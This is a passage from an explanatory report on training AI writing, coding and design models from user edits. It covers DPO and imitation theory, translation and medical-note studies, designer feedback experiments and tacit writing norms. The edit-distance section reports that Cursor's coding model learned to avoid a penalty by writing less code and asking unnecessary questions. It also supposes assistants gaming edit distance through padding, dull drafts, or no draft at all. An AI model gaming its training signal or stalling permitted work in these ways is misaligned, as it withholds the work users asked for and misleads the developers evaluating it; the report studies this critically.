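For example, suppose the ideal model opens a certain email with "Dear Dr Patel" four times as often as with "Hi Sam", and the rest of the email is the same. Users who receive the informal version must then switch to the formal one four times as often as users who receive the formal version switch the other way. Under this assumption, pairs of drafts and edited versions follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which justifies using DPO on them even though the model wrote only the draft.

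The assumption that an indifferent user makes opposite edits equally often is doubtful when one edit takes more work than the other. A manager might like a report equally well with or without a paragraph of background. Deleting the paragraph takes a second, but writing it takes twenty minutes, so her edit log will contain many deletions and few additions. A model trained with that assumption will infer that she prefers short reports.

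Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever draft a user receives, the user turns it into the best possible version with probability at least γ. One round of editing then reduces the distance between the model's outputs and the ideal model's to at most 1 − γ times its previous value. If γ is 0.3, at most 70 per cent of the distance remains.

Incomplete edits matter most for imitation. By the theorem, imitation falls short of the ideal by at most a small error, which shrinks as the log of edits grows, plus an amount proportional to (1 − γ)D, where D is the distance between the original model and the ideal. More data doesn't reduce the second part, because a model that imitates incomplete edits perfectly still produces incompletely edited work. Imitation should therefore do well when users fix nearly everything or when the original model is already close to ideal.

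The DPO theorem has no such remainder, so with enough edits DPO gets as close to the ideal as we like, even if each edit fixes only a little. The number of edits needed depends on coverage, which is how well the pairs in the log prepare the model to rank the texts it will produce after training. If the log contains only short, formal emails, the model may learn little from it about how to rank the long, chatty ones it starts to write. This guarantee also depends on the balance equation.

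The cost method doesn't need the balance equation. It should do well when the original model produces good drafts fairly often and the cost follows a simple rule, such as a weighted sum of a few features.

### Tests with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and DPO on tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), in which a language model simulates the user. They didn't test the cost method because it is hard to implement. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3 32B edited them according to preferences hidden from Llama, such as a respectful tone with a professional greeting. The preferences depended on the kind of source document, so Llama had to infer which ones applied.

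The training data contained 20,000 examples for summaries and 10,000 for emails. "Strong" users edited the draft to meet every preference on their list, while "weak" users chose only some to apply each time. Both wanted the same final text, but strong users moved towards it faster, which corresponds to a higher γ. After training, each model wrote 200 new drafts for a strong user. The table gives the average edit distance in words divided by draft length. Lower is better, and a value of 1 means as many word changes as there were words in the draft.

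| Training method | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| Imitation | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Switching between models | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

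As the theory predicts, imitation nearly halved the amount of editing on summaries when it learned from strong users, but hardly helped when it learned from weak ones. DPO beat imitation in both tasks when the edits came from weak users, also as predicted. Unexpectedly, DPO trained on strong users' edits did worse on summaries than no training (1.079 against 0.946). It even did worse than DPO trained on weak users' edits, although the strong users' edits contained more information.

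The models that used DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before measuring the cost, so the table probably makes these models look better than they are. The repetition plausibly comes from the weakness described above, though the experiment doesn't test this. DPO can lower the probability of both texts and raise that of other text. When an edit rewrites most of a summary, a model can separate the two texts in many ways without learning to write the better one.

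Adding the imitation objective to DPO makes sense because imitation raises the probability of the edited version itself. On summaries, the combination had by far the lowest edit cost, 0.209 with strong users and 0.359 with weak ones. On emails, it matched DPO with strong users but did much worse with weak ones (0.486 against 0.337). Misra and colleagues suspect that they balanced the two objectives poorly, because they chose the balance by how well the model predicted held-out edits, not by how much editing its drafts needed.

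The last row of the table shows another way to combine the methods. The system keeps the imitation, DPO and combined models and chooses one for each new request. It favours the model with the lowest average edit cost so far, but gives some extra weight to models it has tried less often. Because this sends some requests to worse models, the method never had the lowest edit cost in any column, but it avoids very bad results. Its largest gap from the best method was about 0.16, practically the same as for the combined objective, compared with 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for DPO.

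The main pattern held when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in the final test. On summaries with strong users' edits, DPO again did worse than no training (0.965 against 0.850). But each figure averages only three runs, and some varied a lot. Imitation's 0.930, for example, has a spread of 0.19, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Edit distance as an objective

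Every figure in that table is an edit distance, so the table shows which models' output needed less editing but doesn't establish whether those models wrote better.

As the first section showed, edit distance is a poor guide to the importance of a change. Changing "now" to "not" in "The refund is now available" has a distance of only 1. Moving a 100-word paragraph from the bottom of a page to the top can have a distance of 200 (100 deletions and 100 insertions), even though the editor made one decision and used cut and paste. A model trained to minimise edit distance would be penalised up to 200 times as much for misplacing the paragraph as for saying the refund is available when it isn't.

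A model can also reduce editing effort by producing drafts that people don't bother to fix. Suppose one draft of a poster has an ugly margin, and fixing it would improve the poster by 3 and take an effort of 1. Another draft is dull all over and needs a redesign, which would improve it by 5 but take an effort of 6. Under the choice formula from the previous section, with effort and quality in the same units, a reliable editor will fix the first draft and leave the second. The editing effort is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so training favours the dull poster, even though it has more room for improvement.

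Dividing the amount of editing by the length of the draft, as Misra and colleagues do, creates another loophole. If an editor changes 20 words in a 100-word email, the penalty is 0.2. If the model adds 100 words of harmless padding and the editor leaves them in, the penalty falls to 0.1.

Editors may also be content with text that doesn't match their own standard. In the study of wedding vows and letters by Baumler and colleagues, people thought their edited texts sounded like them, although the texts measured closer to AI writing. If the measurements are right, training a model to minimise editing wouldn't push it to close the remaining gap between its text and the person's own style, because people don't edit that gap away.

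Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, trains its coding model Composer on a signal similar to edits, namely how users respond to its work. In a comparison with live users, the new version's changes to code survived 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. But the training also penalised the model for code changes that users didn't want, and, according to the blog AI Beat (2026), the model learned that it could avoid the penalty by not writing code. It began to ask more questions, many of them unnecessary according to daily.dev, a site for programmers, and to write much less code. Cursor then changed the reward. Although Cursor's penalty wasn't an edit distance, a writing assistant that learned from edit distance could avoid the penalty in the same way, by not producing a draft for users to edit.

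Edit distance is still useful for choosing between models trained in other ways, as in the switching method. Switching leaves less room for exploiting the measure because it only picks from a few existing models and doesn't search for new ways to reduce edit distance. Even so, developers should ask some users directly whether they like the results.

### What simulated users leave out

The simulated users in these experiments follow only short written lists of preferences, such as "brief" or "second person narrative". The experiments therefore can't show whether a model can learn qualities that people recognise but struggle to describe, and capturing those qualities is the main reason to learn taste from edits.

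The weak users choose at random which preferences to act on, so every preference eventually appears in the log. Busy people tend to consistently skip whatever is hardest to fix. If someone never has time to reorganise a badly structured report, her log will contain no evidence that she cares about structure, however long it gets. DPO's guarantee that many small edits are enough doesn't help with preferences that never appear.

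The simulated users also had no use for the finished text. Misra and colleagues argue that real users make good edits because they need the result, but their experiments can't test that. The researchers leave a study with people to future work.

### Results from real edits

The best evidence comes from translation, because professional translators have corrected machine output for years. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 7,000 edited translations into German and 9,290 into Russian. They compared imitation with a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the model's scores for the edited and original translations, rather than an ever wider one. They also combined the two methods.

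In Russian, the original model scored 65 out of 100 on a program that rates translations, since it often translated its instructions instead of the text it was given. Preference training alone raised the score only to 73, while imitation raised it to 93.6. The best score, 94.8, came from training the model to imitate the edited versions first and then training it on imitation and preferences together. In German, where the original model already scored 94.8, preference training alone did about as well as imitation, but imitating first again gave the best result.

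Berger and colleagues explain that preference training can raise the better of two texts above the worse one and still leave both improbable, if both were improbable at the start. Training the model to imitate the edited versions first makes them likely, and preference training then teaches it what to avoid. This agrees with Misra and colleagues' results on summaries, and in Berger's study the edits came from people. The best Russian model scored slightly higher than the human-edited versions (93.8), but a program gave the scores, and the researchers used a closely related program to decide when to stop training.

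Edits can also go out of date. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) sought to improve a new translation model using edits that Amazon's translators had made to the output of older, weaker systems. The edited versions were often worse overall than the new model's own translations, but better in a few respects, such as following the company's style guide. For Hindi, *StalePO* selected about 24,000 edits that made the language more conversational or corrected the punctuation.

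Imitating the edited translations raised the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4. Both methods move the model towards the edited version, which is a mistake when the model is already better than that. Amazon's method, StalePO, pushes the model away from both the draft and the edited version, but further from the draft. It also penalises the model if its own earlier answers become less likely, and limits how far its choice of each word can shift. StalePO raised the pass rate by 14.9 points. Professional translators checked a sample of 2,000 segments and found a gain of 13.8 points, mostly in fluency and style, though accuracy fell slightly. Amazon doesn't disclose the actual pass rates, so we can't tell how good the translations were before or after.

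These results also show that the distance to an old edited version can be misleading. Imitation produced the translations closest to the translators' versions, with an edit rate of 50.2 per cent against 51.6 for the untrained model. StalePO's translations were further away, at 53.5 per cent, although far more of them passed the checks. One reason is that the translators had stayed close to the old drafts. Their versions were nearer to the old system's output in 55 per cent of cases and to the new model's in 24 per cent. A translator who edited StalePO's own output might have changed very little, but nobody measured that.

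A different problem arises when editors know things that the model doesn't. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 medical notes that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that more than 45 per cent of the edited notes contained something the model couldn't have found in its inputs, such as a result that came in later. These may be excellent edits, but a model that imitates them learns to add plausible details without evidence. In the restaurant scene from the first section, the editor improved the story by adding that the mother had died, but a model that learned from such edits might invent a death in somebody's email.

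The real notes were private, so Jeong and colleagues tested the training on simulated edits, which used details from hospital summaries that clinicians had written. Three small models trained to imitate all the edits covered more of what clinicians would include, but became less faithful to the patient's records. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to find and undo the edits that the records didn't support, and trained the models on what was left. This kept much of the gain in coverage with little or no loss of faithfulness. Nurse practitioners also checked summaries for ten hospital admissions. In eight cases, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all the edits. After the filtering, the trained model's summary was at least as well supported as the original's in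 nine cases.

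## Designers' revisions compared with rankings, comments and sketches

The experiments in the previous section compared ways of training on existing edits. Repairing a screen takes a designer much longer than voting for one, so a company also needs to know whether edits are worth the extra time. Wu and colleagues tested this at Apple. They asked the same 21 designers for four kinds of feedback on AI-made screens, gave each kind equal time, and trained a model on each.

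### Four kinds of feedback in equal time

Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model that writes code, drafted 32 web pages for each of about 200 short descriptions of app screens. UIClip, an earlier model that scores screenshots for design quality, then picked the best eight of each 32 so that the designers wouldn't spend time on obviously broken pages.

The designers had between 2 and more than 30 years of experience. Each used four tools in random order, for 10.5 minutes per tool. The ranking tool showed two screens side by side and asked which was better designed. The commenting tool showed one screen and took a typed list of criticisms. In the sketching tool, designers drew a box or a point on the screen and attached a short note to it. For revisions, they opened the screen in a design program and changed it themselves. (The program is called Sketch, but it has nothing to do with the sketching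 tool.)

The table shows what they produced. Each time is the total time spent on a tool divided by the number of results. The last column gives the share of screen pairs in which a researcher's preference matched the designer's feedback. Six researchers made these choices in a separate check, without knowing which screen the feedback favoured.

| Feedback | Number collected | Designer's time for each | Who made the preferred version | Researchers' agreement |
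|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 12 seconds | The original model | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 87 seconds | A language model, from the comments | 57.3% |
| Sketches | 181 | 73 seconds | A language model, from the notes and boxes | 63.6% |
| Revisions | 64 | 207 seconds | The designer | 76.1% |

Sketching was faster than commenting because designers could point at an element instead of describing it. The notes on their sketches averaged 42 characters, compared with 87 for comments, and there were more of them per screen. The notes were also more specific, with designers typically requesting a change such as larger text in one place rather than criticizing the whole screen's "poor information hierarchy", as they typically did in comments.

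The designers estimated that they spend about a third of their working time on tasks like revising and only 9 per cent on tasks like ranking. Revising is therefore the closest of the four kinds of feedback to their ordinary work.

### From feedback to a trained model

Every kind of feedback had to become preference pairs. A ranking already is one, and for a revision, the edited version counted as better than the draft. Both images came from the same design program, so a reward model couldn't tell them apart by rendering differences. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortcut in *GUIDE* when they trained a model to tell real app screens from reconstructed copies. The model could often do so from the phone's status bar and navigation buttons, without learning anything about design, so they cropped the top and bottom tenth off every screenshot.

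Comments and sketches show what is wrong with a screen but don't fix it, so Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote each page's code to follow the designer's notes. For sketches, it also received the piece of code under each box. The rewritten page was then treated as better than the original, though no designer approved it. These pairs of pages are sound only if the criticism was right and the model carried it out well. An instruction to enlarge a line of text is easy to follow, but "improve the information hierarchy" leaves nearly every decision to the same model that made the poor screen.

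Wu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model on each kind of pair. It takes a screenshot and a description and gives a score, s. Training reduces

loss = max(0, s(worse) − s(better) + m)

where m is a small margin, here 0.01. If the better screen scores 0.50 and the worse one 0.48, the loss is zero and nothing changes. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 0.03, and training moves them towards the right order. A pair that is already in the right order by more than the margin has no further effect.

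The designers had seen only the best eight of every 32 pages, so their feedback contained few examples of bad design. To make up for this, about half of the training pairs were added from all 32 pages and ordered by UIClip. Every reward model trained for 100 steps of 32 pairs, so about 1,600 of the pairs each one used came from designers, counting repeats. The revision model trained on each of its 64 pairs about 25 times, while the ranking model trained on each of its 1,063 pairs only once or twice.

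The main model could not be trained to imitate the designers' repaired screens, because a design file contains no web code. Instead, it generated 32 pages for each of some 11,600 descriptions, about 400,000 in all, and the reward model scored them. For each description, Wu and colleagues paired the highest-scoring page, as the better example, with a randomly chosen page, as the worse one. They then trained the main model on these pairs with ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model.

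The main model learned from its own best pages, not from the designers' screens, which weakens one argument for edits. Wu and colleagues point out that excellent designs are often unusual, and that a ranking can't reward a design the model never produces, whereas an editor can draw it. In their experiment, though, a designer's unusual layout could only influence the scores. If none of the model's 32 attempts resembled that layout, the model couldn't learn it.

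### How the trained models compared

The same six researchers judged the trained models. In each comparison, they saw screens that two models had made for the same description and chose the better design, without knowing which model had made it. They made 405 comparisons across six models, so each model appeared in about 135.

Training with UIClip and no designer feedback already improved on the original model, partly because it reduced faults like overlapping text. The model trained on sketches performed best, followed by the one trained on revisions. Both beat the original model, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant, even though there were almost three times as many sketches as revisions. Training on comments brought no clear gain. The model trained on rankings performed worst. Wu and colleagues write in their discussion that rankings degraded performance, but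 the drop wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence shows only that training on 1,063 rankings didn't help.

The reward model trained on the 181 sketches also improved two other models, a small one with 3 billion parameters and the newer Qwen3-Coder. The judges preferred the improved Qwen3-Coder to GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model and thought to be far larger, although the sketches had taken less than four hours of designers' time. The comparison covered only static pages, which the judges saw as single screenshots, and the trained models' training had used a fixed prompt format that banned scripts and some kinds of graphics. Even before it received any designer feedback, Qwen3-Coder beat the older model trained on sketches, so moving to a newer generation of model helped more than training on the sketches.

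GPT-5 dates from 2025, and several generations of models have followed it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 as the leading models. Some now come close to professional designers. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) collects blind votes on designs for real client briefs. Claude Fable 5.2 won 73 per cent of its comparisons and the human designs won 74 per cent, while an unreleased system called Gestalt won 90 per cent. Nobody has shown that 181 sketches would still improve models this good. The poor result for comments may be out of date too, since Wu and colleagues expect stronger models to carry out vague comments better than Qwen2.5-Coder did.

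### Are revisions less noisy?

Wu and colleagues treat the researchers' agreement as a measure of data quality, and conclude that designers' labels contain less random error when designers have more control. The figures in the table fit this conclusion, but they would look much the same if the revision pairs were simply easier to judge.

Two drafts that have both survived a quality filter are often about equally good, each with its own faults, whereas a revision pair shows a flawed screen beside the same screen with the flaw repaired. This difference could make people agree more often about which screen is better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section, if two drafts were only 0.2 apart in quality, each person would pick the better one 55 per cent of the time, and two people would choose the same screen 50.5 per cent of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). If a revision improved a screen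 by 1.15, each person would pick the edited version 76 per cent of the time, and two people would agree about 64 per cent of the time. Agreement would rise by 13 points because of the larger gap in quality, even if people judged no more carefully.

That still leaves a gap between 64 and 76 per cent. The editor doesn't have to guess which screen is better, because she knows which one she meant as the improvement. If her edit succeeded, her label is right, and she and the researcher disagree only when the researcher is wrong, so they agree 76 per cent of the time. In this invented example, easier pairs and editing each explain half of the advantage. The real split could be quite different, particularly since some edits make a screen worse.

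Wu and colleagues note that high agreement isn't enough for good training data, and they warn against pairing a very strong model's output with a very weak one's. Everyone would agree on such pairs, but a reward model would learn little from them about subtle differences.

The designers and researchers also answered slightly different questions. When both screens were poor, designers chose the better starting point for repairs, while the researchers always chose the better design. Designers could therefore choose a screen with a sound structure but ugly colours that the researchers would reject. In the *GUIDE* study, three of the 12 participants said they considered how much repair a screen would need when choosing. Lee and colleagues give the example of a screen with the wrong background colour, which a designer can correct in a single step.

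The choice of judges adds some doubt, because all six belonged to the research team. They judged blind, so they couldn't deliberately favour one kind of feedback, but they were experts in human–computer interaction rather than a new sample of designers. If their taste differs from the designers', this check counts the difference as noise. The same six people also judged the trained models, so a reward model that had faithfully learned the designers' taste would have been rated lower wherever that taste differed from the judges'.

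Results from another team suggest that rankings needn't be so noisy. In *DesignSense*, Gopal, Jain and colleagues (2026) at Adobe had people compare graphic layouts. In a trial with about 100 pairs, annotators agreed on which layout was better 81 per cent of the time. That is higher than Apple's figure for revisions, but the two aren't directly comparable because Apple measured agreement between designers and researchers, while Adobe measured it among annotators. The Adobe team also chose pairs that looked as different as possible and let annotators set unclear cases aside by answering "both good" or "both bad". Both choices probably raised agreement, without requiring anyone to edit a layout.

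Finally, the amount of data differed between the kinds of feedback. For a company with a fixed number of designer hours, equal time is the right basis for comparison, and on that basis sketches and revisions were the better use of designers' time. But the comparison doesn't show why they did better. Wu and colleagues suspect that sketches matched revisions only because there were more sketches, and the rankings may have needed more than one or two passes.

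A further experiment could separate these explanations. Designers from outside the team would vote blind on both the existing revision pairs and the ranking pairs. If their votes on the revision pairs matched the researchers' choices about 76 per cent of the time, the advantage would come from the pairs themselves, whereas if agreement stayed near 50 per cent, it would come from the editing. The team would then train reward models on random samples of 64 pairs of each kind, repeat the sampling several times, and have outside designers judge the results.

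The experiment should also include pairs that each consist of a draft and a language model's attempt to improve it without any notes from a designer. These pairs require no designer time. If training on them produced as good a model as training on the sketches did, the benefit would come from comparing drafts with reworked versions, and the designers' criticisms would have added little.

### When two designers make opposite changes

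Wu and colleagues make another argument for edits, "agreeing to disagree", that doesn't depend on the agreement figures. Their example is a checkout screen like the one in the first section. One designer highlights the total with a colour, and another moves it to an emptier part of the page. The two designers' preference pairs don't conflict, because both rank a repaired screen above the same draft. A reward model can satisfy both by scoring the draft 0 and each repaired screen 1.

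Opposite rankings can't be reconciled in this way. If one designer prefers screen X to screen Y and another prefers Y to X, no pair of scores can match both rankings. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fits them best by giving X and Y equal scores, so the two rankings cancel out.

The argument works well for the checkout screen, where both designers see the same fault, but it has problems when they disagree about what the fault is. Suppose a draft has a spacing of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. One designer finds it crowded and raises the spacing to 7. The other thinks it makes customers scroll too much and lowers the spacing to 3. Both edited versions again rank above the draft, so the rankings still don't formally contradict each other.

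What a reward model learns from these edits depends on how it represents quality. If it uses a weighted sum of features, like the perceptron in the previous section, the first edit adds 2 to the weight for spacing and the second subtracts 2, so they cancel out, as opposite votes do. A more flexible model can fit both edits by giving 3 and 7 high scores and 5 a low one, but it then rates moderate spacing as worst, which neither designer believes. The designer who wanted more space would presumably like 3 even less than 5.

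Two designers' edits can make a draft look worse than both edited versions even when, on average, the designers value all three equally. Suppose each designer values the draft at 0, their own version at 1 and the other's version at −1, so that each version averages 0. The draft looks worst only because each designer compared it with their own version and nobody compared the two edited versions with each other. To discover the conflict, someone would have to show each designer the other's version and ask which is better, and the answer would be an explicit label.

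The two designers' edits also avoid contradicting each other only because both started from the same draft. If one designer changed the spacing from 3 to 7 and the other later changed it from 7 to 3 on an otherwise identical screen, their edits would produce the same preference pairs as two opposite rankings.

In the *GUIDE* study, Lee and colleagues built a plug-in for the design program Figma that adapts a screen generator to one designer's choices and edits. Two participants started with the same generator and the same two reference screens from a learning app. After four rounds of feedback, each participant's generator produced a consistent set of screens. One tended towards a light theme with action buttons in several columns, and the other towards a dark green header and elements that filled the screen.

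Lee and colleagues kept the two generators separate, so neither had to satisfy both designers. Pooling the feedback might have led to a style that neither designer wanted, because the scoring model represents the desired style as a single point in a space of styles. It scores each screen by how closely it matches that point, and moves the point after each round of feedback. If one designer's feedback favoured light screens and the other's favoured dark headers, the point would end up somewhere between the two styles.

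### What labels do better

The clearest advantage of rankings is speed. Designers at Apple made about 17 rankings in the time of one revision. If voters pick the better screen 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 13 votes on the same pair is right about 77 per cent of the time, and those votes take less time than a revision. If voters are right only 55 per cent of the time, it takes about 50 votes to reach 76 per cent, which is three times as long as a revision takes. A small improvement in voters' accuracy, from clearer questions or better-chosen pairs, could therefore make rankings more efficient than revisions. This calculation assumes that voters make independent mistakes. If they have different tastes, extra votes mainly show which taste is more common.

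Labels can also come from more people and cover more designs. An editor needs an editable file and the skill to improve it, but almost anyone can vote. Design Arena gives each request to four AI models and shows the anonymous results in pairs until the voter has ranked all four. The site reports millions of users in more than 190 countries. For *UICrit* (2024), experienced designers rated 983 screens and wrote 3,059 critiques, each with a box around the part of the screen it referred to. Wu and colleagues' 64 revisions can't cover nearly as many kinds of screen.

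Unlike edits, votes can also be used to judge which of two unrelated designs is better. Wu and colleagues themselves used votes to find out which of their models had improved. Those votes could be informative even though the designers' rankings weren't, because trained models may differ from each other much more than two drafts that passed the same filter do.

A simple vote forces people to pick a winner even when both designs are bad. DesignSense tries to solve this by letting annotators answer "left", "right", "both good" or "both bad". Each of its 10,235 pairs shows the same text and images in two arrangements, so only the layout can affect the choice. Gopal and colleagues had already used AI models to remove layouts with overlapping elements and tidy up the rest, but annotators still marked a significant number of pairs "both bad".

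Letting annotators answer that both layouts were good or both were bad made agreement harder. In the trial, annotators gave the same answer 56 per cent of the time when all four options were available, where random answers would match 25 per cent of the time. The trained model matched the annotators on 52 per cent of the test pairs, against 38.5 per cent for the best of the general-purpose models tested, all of them from 2025 or earlier. Nearly all of this gain came from recognising when both layouts were good or both were bad, which the model learned from the extra options. When both the annotator and the model chose one layout over the other, the two models matched the annotators about equally often, at 73 and 72 per cent.

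Gopal and colleagues also used their model to choose the best of ten layouts from an AI generator. This raised the share of layouts that beat the human designer's original from 16.6 to 20.2 per cent. The improvement is modest, and GPT-5 judged the comparisons, though it had agreed with human annotators on only about 38 per cent of the pairs in the four-option test.

A designer can also provide both a label and an edit in one sitting. In the *GUIDE* study, 12 practitioners chose one of eight generated screens (the label) and then edited the chosen screen. They spent an average of 3.3 minutes and 27.6 editing actions per screen, though one participant averaged 51 actions and another only 7. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of updating their scoring model. One added the finished screen to the reference set and recomputed the average. The other moved the model towards the chosen screen and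 away from the seven rejected ones.

The choices were more useful than the finished screens. By the end, the scoring model trained on them ranked the participant's pick above a rejected screen 59.6 per cent of the time on a fixed set of screens. Adding the finished screens brought no improvement, and eventually did worse than keeping the original references. The test favoured choices because the scoring model had to predict more choices of the same kind. Averaging also uses an edited screen as just another example, without accounting for what the designer changed.

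The system did use those changes to rewrite the design guidelines that the generator follows. Participants preferred screens from the generator adapted with both choices and edits over the original generator's screens in 61.5 per cent of 239 blind comparisons. Lee and colleagues didn't test how much the edits contributed to this result.

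## Unstated norms in professional writers' edits

Designers often disagree about how to fix a screen design, but members of a profession also share standards. Style guides and textbooks state some of these, while others show mainly in what people correct. Edits may be the best record of the unstated ones, and professional writers have edited more than a thousand AI-written paragraphs.

### How to recognise a tacit norm

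Suppose a magazine editor makes four changes to a short story. She puts two spaces after every full stop, changes "advisor" to "adviser", splits sentences to remove semicolons, and cuts "furious" from "He slammed the door, furious."

The two spaces are a habit from when she learned to type, and she doesn't mind if other people type differently. "Adviser" is an explicit house rule, because the magazine's style sheet requires that spelling. Removing semicolons is a personal preference. She finds them fussy but knows that plenty of good writers like them. The style sheet doesn't mention slammed doors, but most of her colleagues would also cut "furious", because the slam already shows the anger. If a colleague had cut the word from her own sentence, she would probably agree.

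When the editor cuts "furious", she follows a tacit norm, one that she and her colleagues enforce but haven't stated. The example suggests testing whether a colleague would correct the same thing and whether the editor would accept that correction herself. Her edits to spaces and semicolons fail this test because her colleagues would have left both alone. Her spelling correction passes, but the norm behind it isn't tacit because anyone can look up the spelling. A junior editor may accept a correction only because it comes from her boss, and two colleagues may happen to share a dislike, so the test works best with several colleagues of equal rank.

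The best-known account of unstated knowledge is Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others, but we usually can't say how. Polanyi noted that the police had partly solved this problem by giving witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features to assemble into a face. A witness can recognise a nose she couldn't have described. Similarly, an editor can show what a paragraph should have been without describing what was wrong with it.

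Polanyi was writing about what one person knows, such as how to recognise a face, which involves no standard that other people enforce. A tacit norm also needs a group whose members correct one another. Such a norm can be partly stated. Writing teachers tell students "show, don't tell", but every story has to tell the reader some things. The slogan doesn't specify which, and experienced editors decide case by case.

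### From 50 complaints to seven categories

Chakrabarty and colleagues, whose restaurant scene appeared in the first section, collected writers' edits in a dataset called LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished). They took paragraphs from publications such as the *New Yorker* and the *New York Times* and used GPT-4o to turn each one into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024, then wrote paragraphs from these instructions. The models' paragraphs averaged 205 words, and about three-quarters were literary fiction.

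The prompt told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to focus on "nuance, simplicity, and subtext". These instructions cover much of the standard the writers later applied, yet the writers found plenty of clichés and ornament to remove. Perhaps the instructions leave most of the norm unstated, as Polanyi would predict, or perhaps these models couldn't write that way.

In a first round, eight writers edited 25 paragraphs each. All had a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American postgraduate degree in creative writing. For each change, they selected a passage, rewrote it and named the problem in their own words. They made about 1,600 edits and used 50 names for the problems. Two of the researchers then sorted these names into seven categories.

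| Category | Some of the writers' own terms | Writers who raised it (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | "Weird phrasing", "Inelegant" | 8 |
| Cliché | "Hackneyed" | 8 |
| Unnecessary exposition | "Fluff", "Show don't tell" | 8 |
| Lack of specificity and detail | "Overly general", "Creating a scene" | 7 |
| Purple prose (distractingly ornate writing) | "Overwrought", "Ornamental" | 6 |
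| Poor sentence structure | "Run-on sentence", "Transition" | 4 |
| Tense inconsistency | "Wrong tense" | 4 |

The researchers kept a category only if at least four of the eight writers had raised it, so some of the agreement between writers came from the method. But this cut-off removed only about 5 per cent of the original names, and grouping the names into categories probably did more to create agreement. "Mixed metaphor" and "Too wordy" both became purple prose, although a writer could easily object to one and tolerate the other. Most writers will have something to put in each category when the categories are that broad.

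Eighteen writers, including three from the first round, then edited all 1,057 paragraphs. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. Awkward phrasing accounted for 28 per cent of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20, unnecessary exposition for 18 and clichés for 17. The writers had to assign each edit to one of the seven categories or to "Other", which they chose only ten times.

Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as evidence that the list is complete. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because choosing a listed category is easier than naming a new one. The writers also received example edits for each category before they began, so some of their later agreement may come from this training rather than from norms they already shared.

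One writer emailed the researchers about the models' frequent use of "seem to", as in "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do. He said the phrase was inelegant rather than wrong, and that many writing teachers had told him to avoid it. His comment shows how a norm can pass from teacher to student without appearing in any grammar book.

The researchers also used a program to search for word patterns that were common in the AI paragraphs but not in the human originals. One pattern included phrases such as "a mix of pride and" and "a sense of wonder and". The writers had changed 54 per cent of these phrases, though none of the seven categories specifically covers the pattern. They had dealt with each case separately, under categories such as cliché or exposition. They changed only 27 per cent of the phrases in another pattern, which included "the weight of past grievances".

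### Do colleagues make the same corrections?

Three of the writers independently edited the same 50 paragraphs, which tests whether colleagues would correct the same things. They averaged 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. Their agreement on where to edit was 0.57, meaning that roughly 57% of the text one writer marked was also marked by another. How good this is depends on how much text they marked, because marking more text creates more overlap by chance. If each writer marked a random third of a paragraph, agreement would be about 0.33. Agreement fell to 0.23 when a match also required the same category of edit.

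In one example, a narrator describes some numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", and all three writers removed the phrase. Two called it a cliché. One of them replaced it with "The numbers stared back", and the other with a new image of numbers "barreling over one another". The third called it unnecessary exposition and deleted it. Chakrabarty and colleagues think both labels are correct, because a clichéd comparison often tells readers what they have already worked out.

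The three writers agreed that the phrase should be removed, but disagreed about why and what should replace it. By the test above, removing it follows a norm, while the barreling numbers are one writer's choice. A model trained to imitate all three edited versions would learn both as if they were equally shared. The low agreement on categories also fits Polanyi's view, since people who recognise a fault before they can name it will often name it differently, though a simpler explanation is that the categories overlap.

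The writers did not always agree on whether a passage needed changing. The same paragraph contains the phrase "an unsettling sense of mystery that gnawed at me". One writer deleted it as purple prose, another labelled it a cliché and replaced it with an invented scene of whispering in a hallway, and the third left it unchanged.

The amount of editing was only a weak guide to how bad a writer thought a draft was. Each writer scored every paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers adjusted these scores because the writers used the scale so differently, with one giving drafts a median score of 7 and another a median of 2. The correlation between a draft's adjusted score and the edit distance was −0.31. Drafts with lower scores tended to receive more editing, but either measure accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in the other.

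Writers made fewer edits for clichés and awkward phrasing in the drafts they rated more highly, but they cut exposition about as often from high-rated drafts as from low-rated ones. Even the better AI paragraphs may have had too much exposition, or these writers may cut exposition routinely, whether or not it does much harm.

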